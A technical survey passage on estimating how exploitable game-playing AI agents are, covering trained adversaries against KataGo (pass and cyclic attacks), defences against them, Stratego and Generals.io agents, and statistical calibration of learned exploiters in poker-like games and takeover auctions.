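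The lock is a worst case. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a theorem that there is a problem on which a simple exploration rule needs exponentially many samples. Real games can be easier. A victim might lose to thousands of different lines, and if $k$ of the $2^H$ possible lines win, the average wait for a first win falls to $2^H/k$ games. In poker the exploiter also wins or loses chips in every hand, so it gets useful feedback long before it finds the best plan. Still, *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes this kind of chain as very representative of problems with sparse rewards, and a win-or-lose game against a much stronger opponent is one.

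More careful exploration can open the lock quickly. If a wrong choice ends the game at once, a learner that remembers every wrong choice needs at most 21 games for 20 decisions. General algorithms that favour unfamiliar actions need a number of games polynomial in $H$, the number of actions and the number of states. Go has so many states that this guarantee is of little use there. A bad move in Go also doesn't usually end the game, so the exploiter may play on for a hundred moves before it loses, without finding out which move caused the loss.

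### Head starts and extra feedback

A curriculum helps by splitting the long winning line into stages. In the first stage, the victim could be weakened so that it punishes only mistakes in the last five of the 20 decisions. Random play beats this victim once in 32 games on average. The next victim also punishes mistakes in the five decisions before those. The exploiter has already learned the last five, so it only has to find five new ones, which again takes about 32 games. If it forgets nothing, it needs about 128 games for all four stages.

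| Decisions in the winning line | Average games to the first win, random play | Average games with stages of five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 128 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 256 |

The example assumes that the moves that beat a weakened victim are also part of the sequence of moves that beats the full-strength victim. If they are not, the exploiter learns the wrong habits in the early stages. In the Go experiments, enough of what the exploiter learned seems to have carried over from one stage to the next.

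Uchendu and colleagues prove a more general version of this speed-up. In their method, an existing "guide" policy plays the first part of each game and the learner takes over near the end. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier. After $T$ games, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the learner's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{T^{1/2}},$$

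so the number of games needed grows polynomially with $H$ instead of exponentially. The constant $C$ measures how well the guide covers the right situations. If the best policy reaches a situation with probability $p$, the guide has to reach it with probability at least $p/C$. The guide can play badly once it gets there.

This condition may be hard to meet for an exploiter. A strong conventional player, which seems a natural guide, mostly reaches ordinary positions, where the victim has trained most. If the victim's weakness appears only in strange positions that the guide never reaches, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

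An exploiter can also get a head start by imitating people. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, researchers trained exploiters against the top-rated agent for each of four sizes of team set. Each exploiter began as a copy of a network trained to imitate recorded play. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents. One of the study's strongest agents had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, so its strength against people did not protect it from an opponent trained to beat it.

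Another approach is to give the exploiter feedback before the game ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add the victim's own evaluation to the exploiter's reward:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\alpha\gamma\max_{a'}Q_v(s',a').$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next position, $Q_v$ is the victim's estimate of how well it will do from there, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term, which is dropped at the end of the game. The exploiter gets more reward for moves that lead to positions where $Q_v$ is low. Within a fixed training time, this exploiter learned much faster than a standard DQN in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In a version of the Atari game Boxing that ended at ten points, it did better than a DQN rewarded only for the final result but worse than one rewarded for every punch.

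The extra term can change which policy is optimal for the exploiter, as Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge, but the lower bound remains valid as long as the final matches use the real score. A more serious drawback for measuring exploitability is that the victim's evaluation may be wrong in exactly the positions where it is most exploitable. If that evaluation stays favorable until the moment the victim loses, the extra reward steers the exploiter away from the winning line. In Connect Four, an agent that copied the opponent's evaluations with the sign reversed failed to learn and settled at a score of about −0.75. The opponent looked only three moves ahead, so its evaluations were poor. The main method used the same evaluations at a weight of 0.01 and still benefited from them.

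Researchers also have to decide how long to let an exploiter train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained exploiters for the video game StarCraft II to improve its main agent. Each had 8 graphics processors, against 32 for the main agent, and trained for at least 76.5 million steps, or about 12 hours. After that, the program checked at intervals whether to reset the exploiter, let it inherit another model or continue its training. The new types of exploiter either had less to explore or could train for longer before starting again. If every exploiter were reset after 12 hours, one that needed 13 hours to find its first win would look the same as one that would never win.

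### Learning effort as a second measure

How long an exploiter takes to learn can also distinguish policies that have similar exploitability. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exact exploitability of 1 chip per game, nearly the same as the 1.01 of a policy from seven iterations of CFR+. But when Timbers and colleagues trained ISMCTS-BR against each policy, the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit. An exploiter can beat a player who always folds just by not folding first, whereas to take full advantage of the CFR+ policy, it has to learn which hands to bet, call and fold in many different situations.

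Learning effort can be defined as the number of training games an exploiter needs before its average winnings reach a chosen level. It is especially useful in win-or-lose games, where a nearly sound program and a hopeless one can both have the maximum exploitability. A low level measures how soon the exploiter finds any weakness, while a high one measures how long it takes to exploit most weaknesses. In a large game, researchers cannot set the level at, say, 95% of what the best response would win, because nobody knows that value.

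The estimate also depends on the learner's network, starting policy, reward and training curriculum, and on luck in early exploration. In the combination-lock example, beating the same victim takes about a million games from scratch and 128 with a curriculum. ISMCTS-BR uses the victim's action probabilities, which a real opponent may not have. Timbers and colleagues suggest that limited access to an agent could make it unrealistic for adversaries to probe for its worst case. The unit used to measure training also matters, because a game against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move takes far more computation than a hand against a stored poker strategy.

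For these reasons, learning effort is most useful for comparing victims under one fixed training procedure. As an absolute measure, the effort used in a successful run is an upper bound on the effort needed, because a better-designed exploiter might have learned faster. An exploiter's winnings, by contrast, give a lower bound on exploitability. A run that fails after 100,000 steps shows only that this procedure needs more than 100,000.

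## Trained adversaries against superhuman game programs

Researchers have also trained exploiters against programs that no human can beat in ordinary play. The approach began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues started with humanoid robots that had learned physical contests through self-play, then froze one side's policy and trained a new opponent against it. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The new blocker often won by lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

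Those victims performed below human level, so their flaws might simply have reflected limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, turned to KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and yet it loses to human amateurs. (Wang and colleagues read the AlphaZero results of Timbers and colleagues as a 90% win rate against the program without search, but only 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.)

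### How the adversary trains

KataGo combines a tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

The adversary plays by the ordinary rules. During training and play it can run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot access the network's weights. Its own network starts from random weights and needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. The researchers looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to opponents KataGo would beat, because they did not want to train a better Go player.

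The adversary chooses its moves with Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). Like ISMCTS-BR, A-MCTS searches against the victim's policy instead of a copy of the adversary.

A-MCTS-S, the version that requires less computation, samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy network. This models KataGo almost exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs KataGo's search at every victim turn in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. One adversary won 88% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used A-MCTS-R, and 15% when it used A-MCTS-S.

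A randomly initialized adversary loses practically every game to KataGo, so it could have lacked a reward signal, as the failed chess exploiters did. But KataGo's training code also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary can learn something about Go from games it loses.

The adversary also trained on a curriculum. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on once it won more than half its games. The strongest adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later networks without search. The remaining 17 used the final network and gradually raised its search from 2 visits to 131,072, with a required win rate of 75%.

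### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It claimed one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board and count an empty region for neither player if it touches stones of both colours. KataGo passed without capturing the stray stones, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

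KataGo had trained with these rules more than with any other set, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so it was not simply playing by human conventions.

The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass would be harmless in ordinary positions. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The patched KataGo was slightly weaker, winning about 46% of its games against the original, and it had a new flaw. In some positions, whoever plays next in a shared area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass, but the rule forces the patched program to play. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched program, but it lost to the original.

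### The cyclic attack

A new adversary, trained from scratch against the patched program, wins in a different way. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The adversary also beats the original KataGo, so its strategy does not depend on the passing rule.

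The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. The last column gives the average payoff, $2w-1$ for a win rate of $w$, which is again the lower bound on exploitability.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
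| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two results are from only 50 games each, and the true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be as low as 58%. Still, the adversary won most of its games at that setting, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the flaw. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own.

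KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. It often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The Minimax Exploiter's extra reward would probably have helped little here.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 Nvidia V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A checkpoint from about halfway through, which had used 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The pass adversary needed only 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's computation. The cyclic adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but each game late in its curriculum took a lot of computation because the victim searched so deeply.

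### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Win rates this low give no positive lower bound on exploitability. But a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program, so even a few wins suggest that these programs share KataGo's flaw.

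Human players provided much stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players used the same attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

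KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse games. It had also played about 57 million games against itself. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. The amateurs who played KataGo could have beaten the adversary, but they had no reason to play like it. In self-play, KataGo's opponent was always another copy of KataGo, which had learned the same habits and also rarely produced positions that exposed these weaknesses.

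The results also contradict the influential idea that, in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles fade as players become more skilled. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who do not know the adversary's strategy, a cycle that no rating based on ordinary matches would have predicted.

### Three defences and new adversaries

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games when the victim used 4,096 visits.

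Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this kind of test on three defences. They measured how well the old adversary did against each defended program, then trained new adversaries against it. Compute is in V100 GPU-days and includes training the network each adversary started from. Brackets show this total as a share of the victim's compute.

| Defended program | Original adversary's win rate | New adversary | New adversary's win rate | New adversary's compute |
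|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 (6%) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 (13%) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 (9%) |
| Iterated training, ninth version | Low single digits | Cyclic, ninth in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 (26%) |
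| Iterated training, ninth version | Low single digits | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 (5%) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits | 2,632 (467%) |

Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than the earlier paper, so they put the original adversary's compute at 10% of its victim's rather than 14%.

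#### Hand-built positions

Wu made the first defence by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the attack was already under way. After a year of this training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, a result that on its own would have suggested that the weakness was fixed.

But a further-trained cyclic adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, and another, the "gift" adversary, found a new attack. It gets KataGo to needlessly give up two stones where Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively captured. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

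Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. The network from that May still lost 75% of its games to a new cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits. Almost all of the compute used to train this adversary went into its starting network, which had trained against an older KataGo. Anyone who already had that network would have needed about 290 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

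#### Iterated training

A natural response is to repeat the cycle until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

Each version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just faced in training. The next adversary usually won again, though the fifth, sixth and eighth did relatively badly against their own targets. The ninth adversary trained for longer and beat those targets too, even at high visit counts. The researchers conclude that the three weaker adversaries had got stuck in training and that their targets, which had looked like the most robust of the series, were no more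 robust than the last one.

An estimate of how exploitable the final victim is can depend heavily on which adversary a researcher trains. One new adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the victim used 4,096. The ninth adversary in the main series won 59% against the victim at 4,096 visits. A team that had trained only the new adversary could have mistaken 4,096 visits for an adequate defence.

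The ordinary KataGo network from before the defence beat the victim more often than either adversary did, winning 66% of games when it and the victim each used 4,096 visits. That gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.32, compared with 0.18 from the best adversary. The hardened victim had become weaker at normal Go, so the adversaries' win rates alone would have understated how much an opponent could gain.

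#### A different network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it only on its own games and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

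The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. Its total training compute was more than four times the transformer's, but most of that had gone into beating KataGo, and the further training used less than the transformer's 563 GPU-days. The attack's success shows that the flaw can occur without convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. A separate group found in 2024 that a hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network but still mishandled some cyclic positions.

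With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since playing only against an equal may give a program no incentive to explore unusual positions. They did not test this directly. The defences made attacks harder, particularly at high visit counts, and attack win rates of 27% and 42% at 65,536 visits give no positive lower bound on exploitability. But even those wins expose mistakes that people would avoid. An amateur can counter the cyclic attacks in the table almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured.

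### The Stratego and Generals.io agents

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that other training methods might produce more robust programs. One candidate is regularised learning designed to approach an equilibrium, which DeepMind used for its Stratego program, DeepNash. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) reports that Ataraxos, a Stratego program that used a related method, reached a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. Training an exploiter against Ataraxos would test whether this kind of learning also removes hidden weaknesses.

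The best-known evidence for its strength comes from matches. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss for the program in a 20-game series against a four-time world champion. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the program also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship.

The series against Niemeijer tested the program harder than an ordinary match would, because the program did not adapt between games and Niemeijer, who knew this, had three weeks to look for weaknesses. On the scale used for Go, Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game, which gives no positive lower bound on the program's exploitability. But 20 games are very few for a search. Even the simple pass attack on KataGo took about 92,000 training games to learn, and the cyclic attack took about a million. People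 had also been free to probe KataGo's public bots for years without finding the cyclic attack.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two armies try to capture each other's base on a map that is mostly hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for it in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent trained by playing only against its current self, without a pool of past opponents or exploiters. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

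The paper bases its claim that the agent is superhuman on four records: the official rankings, ratings recalculated from every game on the ladder, the agent's own results, and its matches against the strongest people and programs. None of these opponents had trained specifically against it. The closest thing to a search for weaknesses was its 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time. Mithraaaa won 67. The paper reports only the total, so readers can't tell whether Mithraaaa's results improved with practice.

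Straka and colleagues have a reason to expect some robustness. The network they deployed is an average over roughly the last thousand training steps, and they argue that it should still be able to handle opponents that the latest version no longer faces. They tested this by playing the averaged network against the latest version. From step 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was ahead by 65 rating points on average, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. This shows that averaging makes the agent stronger against the latest version, but training an exploiter against each version would measure robustness more directly.

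Such a test should not take much compute. The researchers have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns per second on one GPU. Training the agent took 28 GPU-days, so an exploiter that needed the same 14% share of training compute as the cyclic adversary would take about four GPU-days. The share could be quite different in a game with hidden information, where the exploiter also has to work out what the agent cannot see.

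## How close learned estimates come to exact values

Suppose someone trained an exploiter against the Generals.io agent and it won 0.2 per game in a test match. The agent's true exploitability could differ from 0.2 because the exploiter falls short of a best response, or because one side was lucky in the match. In symbols,

$$\text{reported figure}=\varepsilon(\pi)-\delta+\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the exact exploitability, $\delta$ is the search error and $\eta$ is the sampling error. The search error is never negative, so it can only lower the figure. The sampling error averages zero and can push the figure either way.

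Playing more test games reduces only the sampling error. If each game pays 1 or −1, the standard error of the average is about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ games, or 0.03 for 1,000 games and 0.003 for 100,000. A long match can therefore give a precise estimate of a weak exploiter's average payoff. The reported margin of error usually covers luck in the match, and sometimes variation between training runs, but not weaknesses in the policy that every run missed.

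In small games, researchers can remove sampling error by computing values exactly. The exp-a-spiel package from Rudolph and colleagues computes the exact average result between any two policies, as well as exact exploitability. The difference between what a best response wins and what a learned exploiter wins is then entirely search error.

### Picking the best of several exploiters

If researchers train several exploiters and use the same games to pick the best one and to estimate its score, the estimate is biased upwards, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck in those games. The table shows the average overestimate when all the exploiters are equally good and each plays a separate test match with payoffs of 1 or −1.

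| Exploiters tested | Overstatement in standard errors | After 1,000 games each | After 100,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

If the victim plays a perfect equilibrium policy and three exploiters each break even against it, the highest-scoring exploiter will still appear to win 0.027 per game on average. This bias is smaller when one exploiter is clearly better than the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of many saved versions of a single exploiter causes the same bias.

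The solution is to choose the winner, have it play a new set of games, and report only the results of those games. Rudolph and colleagues used the same approach to compare training methods. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three training runs each, then re-ran the five best settings with ten new random seeds. They computed exploitability exactly, so the luck came from the training runs. Without the re-runs, that luck would have made the methods look less exploitable than they were.

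### Taking the luck out of a match

AIVAT reduces the sampling error without extra games. It needs a rough estimate $v$ of how well the exploiter is doing in each position, and it corrects the result $u$ of a game for every random event whose probabilities are known:

$$u^*=u-\sum_t\Big[v(h_t,a_t)-\sum_a p_t(a)\,v(h_t,a)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the event that occurred at history $h_t$, and $p_t(a)$ is the probability of each possible event $a$. Suppose that in Kuhn poker $v$ assigns the exploiter 0.4 chips for a king, −0.1 for a queen and −0.3 for a jack, which average to zero. If the exploiter gets the king and wins 1 chip, AIVAT subtracts 0.4 and records 0.6.

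The bracketed term averages zero even if $v$ is badly wrong, so the correction adds no bias. A better $v$ removes more of the noise, and halving the standard deviation cuts the number of games needed by three quarters. AIVAT works well for exploiter tests because the researcher knows both players' policies and can correct for their random choices as well as for the cards. It does not reduce search error.

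### A calibration on takeover auctions

Measuring the search error requires running the estimator on policies whose exact exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues did this for ISMCTS-BR, mostly with crude players. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did it for exploiters trained with PPO, using a model of corporate takeovers.

In the model, two bidders compete for a company that is worth the same to both, but neither knows its value. Each receives a noisy private signal of the value and submits a sealed bid. The higher bidder pays its bid and gets the company. Each bidder's score is its own profit minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

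Naboulsi created victim policies of known exploitability by mixing a near-equilibrium policy with uniformly random bids in different proportions. He trained one exploiter per seat on 64,000 games, then measured its gain over 20,000 test games, with a standard error of roughly 0.01. Most of the results in the table below are averages over five training runs. The first four rows come from the main single-signal game, and the rest come from a version in which each bidder can receive several signals.

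| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Reading | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.0037 (near-equilibrium) | 0.001 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.008 (near-equilibrium) | 0.000 | 0% |

The top estimate in the table is 0.003 above the exact value. No legal opponent can exceed that value on average, so the excess must be sampling error. Further down the table, the estimates fall short by amounts that look small in absolute terms but are large as percentages. With one signal, the estimator is never off by more than 0.011, but it finds only about half of an exploitability of 0.020. Murgoci and colleagues saw the opposite effect in Kuhn poker, where their agent's winnings against unfamiliar opponents looked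 flat during training while its share of what a best response would have won kept rising. Reporting both the absolute figure and the percentage is therefore useful.

Naboulsi puts the limit of reliable tracking at about 0.04 with one signal and about 0.10 with three. The shortfall probably grows because the exploiter has more to learn from the same number of games. One signal has five possible values and there are six possible bids, so the exploiter has to compare 30 combinations and can try each about 2,000 times. Three signals make 750 combinations, which leaves about 85 tries for each.

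Even so, this is an easy search problem because each bidder acts once and learns the result immediately. An exploiter in Go may have to find dozens of good moves in a row before it wins anything.

### What a reading of zero supports

Naboulsi then applied the estimator to an auction with six possible values, six bids and eight signals per bidder. The game has about $6.1\times10^{14}$ histories, and Naboulsi treats exact exploitability as infeasible to compute. The exploiters won 0.999 against random play and 0.071 against a naive bidder that bids its best guess of the company's value. The estimate was 0.000 for policies trained with PPO and a close variant. Naboulsi concludes that these policies are exploitable for less than about 0.04.

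The calibration does not support that figure. The threshold of 0.04 comes from auctions with one signal, and it had already risen to 0.10 with three. Naboulsi argues that it stays low with eight, citing a smaller game in which the estimator's "floor" did not rise between one and four signals. But that floor is the standard error of the test match, so it measures sampling error, not how much the search misses. With eight signals a bidder can see 1.68 million sets of signals, and 64,000 training games can cover less than 4% of them, so the exploiter has to generalise to the rest.

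Naboulsi also doubled the exploiter's training and widened its network, but the estimates for random play and the naive bidder did not change. This suggests that the search had converged against those two policies. It is weaker evidence of convergence against the trained policies, whose weaknesses may be harder to learn.

The 0.000 may also hide losses, because Naboulsi rounds negative results up to zero. A copy of the victim would break even on average, and its measured gain would be above zero about half the time. The exploiters' gains averaged 0.000 over three runs against each trained policy, which suggests that they may have lost and so done worse than a copy of the victim would. The unrounded figures would show the size of any losses.

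More generally, calibrating on mixtures can make an estimator look more accurate than it would be against a trained network. Random bids spread mistakes over every situation, so the exploiter encounters them from its first training game. A trained network plays well in the situations it saw often, and its worst mistakes may be rare and severe. For example, most training runs would find no weakness in the combination-lock victim described earlier, which loses only to one line of 20 exact moves. If the same victim played a random move one time in ten, almost any competent opponent would start winning games, and the estimator would look accurate. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack shows that trained programs can have rare, severe flaws.

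Rare mistakes matter much less in the auction, however, because a bidder cannot influence the other bidder's signals, whereas an exploiter in Go can steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. If the victim bids badly only on signals that turn up once in 1,000 games, an opponent can profit in only about one game in 1,000. The objection about rare mistakes is therefore mainly a reason not to apply the auction's calibration to games with many moves. In the auction, the exploiter is more likely to fail by missing small mistakes spread over many signals.

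There is some reason to expect such mistakes. When Naboulsi trained PPO on single-signal auctions of increasing size without re-tuning it, the lowest exact exploitability it reached rose from 0.006 in a game with 2,005 states to 0.128 in one with 364,765. Those games grew by adding values and bids, so the trend may not apply to adding signals, but the results show that the exploitability of PPO policies in larger auctions can be well above 0.04.

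An exact calculation could settle the matter, because the auction has a convenient structure. Once the company's value $W$ is fixed, the two bidders' signals are independent. The victim's policy $\pi_v$ therefore affects the exploiter only through how often it makes each bid $b'$ at each value:

$$q(b'\mid W)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid W)\,\pi_v(b'\mid s).$$

The sum runs over the 1.68 million signal sets $s$, and the result is a table of just 36 numbers. For each of its own signal sets $s'$, the exploiter then picks the bid $b$ with the highest value of

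$$\sum_W \Pr(W\mid s')\sum_{b'}q(b'\mid W)\,u(b,b',W),$$

where $u$ is its score. The whole calculation takes on the order of 100 million multiplications, plus one run of the victim's network on each signal set, which is practical on a laptop. Naboulsi uses the same structure to solve smaller auctions exactly for the economic part of the paper. The enormous number of histories rules out solving the game by walking through its tree, but it does not prevent an exact measurement of a fixed policy.

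Naboulsi could have calibrated the estimator on better test policies. For the main single-signal game, the paper reports exact exploitability for networks trained by several methods, including averages of 0.016 for PPO, 0.122 for Deep CFR (a neural version of CFR) and 0.496 for NFSP, which learns best responses to its own past play. Running the estimator on these networks would have tested it on the kinds of mistakes that training produces.

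### Agreement between two approximations

Learned estimates have rarely been compared with exact values for trained networks. Rudolph and colleagues list about two dozen earlier papers, showing the games for which each reported exact exploitability and those for which it reported approximate exploitability or match results. None reports both kinds of result for the same game. The exact values all come from small games, the largest being a form of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information states, so they could not be used to check the approximate figures for larger games.

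An appendix to the same paper describes something close to such a check. To test their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained policies with magnetic mirror descent, a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small and the policy fairly random. They measured approximate exploitability of around 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. The 2023 paper that introduced the method reported 0.15 ± 0.01 and 0.20 ± 0.01.

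This shows that the measurement is reproducible but not that it is accurate, since two learned exploiters that miss the same weaknesses would give the same wrong figure. The appendix gives no exact values for these policies, although the paper's software can compute them for both games in a minute or two per policy. Comparing learned estimates with exact values over many trained networks would be a much more demanding calibration than the auction mixtures, because these games have up to 27 million information states and take many moves.

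### Readings near the maximum

A high exploiter win rate can limit the search error without calibration. If an exploiter wins 95% of its games, its win rate is at most 5 percentage points below that of a best response.

*FightLadder* (2024), a set of benchmarks based on fighting games, includes estimates of how exploitable Street Fighter agents are. The researchers trained agents with five methods that involve learning opponents, plus one agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. They then froze each agent and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter's results stopped improving. The exploiters won 88% to 100% of rounds on average, depending on the agent and the side of the screen it played on. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes the same experiments.

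*FightLadder* uses the exploiter's win rate as the measure of an agent's exploitability, but even an unexploitable agent would lose about half its rounds to an equal opponent. The study's win rates of 88% to 100% correspond to payoffs of 0.76 to 1 on the scale used for Go. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, no estimate in the study can be more than 12 percentage points too low, apart from sampling error.

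The exploiters' win rates are too close to 100% to rank the agents reliably. In the left-hand position, the best agent from league training, which uses a pool of past agents and exploiters, was rated 1,682, and the best from two PPO learners trained against each other was rated 1,082. A 600-point gap normally means the higher-rated agent wins about 97% of games, yet exploiters beat these two agents 94% and 96% of the time, with margins of error of several points. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

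### Readings well below the maximum

When a victim loses only a little to its exploiter, the search error could be much larger than the measured exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) presents such a case. Its agent, Solly, plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker in which each player holds three private digits from 1 to 3 and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may make one higher bid instead of showing the hands.

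The researchers trained DQN exploiters against versions of Solly saved at different stages of training. In the three-player game, one exploiter trained for a million steps against two copies of Solly. Its average reward was about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training and about 0.25 against the more advanced versions. A copy of Solly in the exploiter's place would average 0 over the three seats, and a player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. Each reported reward is the average of the last ten evaluations of 1,000 rounds each, which avoids the bias from picking the best evaluation.

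Dewey and colleagues describe the figure as a lower bound. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 probably reflects real improvement, but it could also partly mean that Solly's remaining weaknesses are harder for DQN to find. A network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so they concluded that network size was not the limit. Exploration and the learning algorithm remain untested as possible limits. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiments, the exploiter's win rate also levelled off, then more than doubled with a curriculum.

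In the two-player game, the exploiter won \$12 ± \$3 per 100 hands at a stake of \$1 a hand. Expert human players finished \$4 ahead after 100 hands, with a standard error of \$10, so they played too few hands to detect a weakness of this size.

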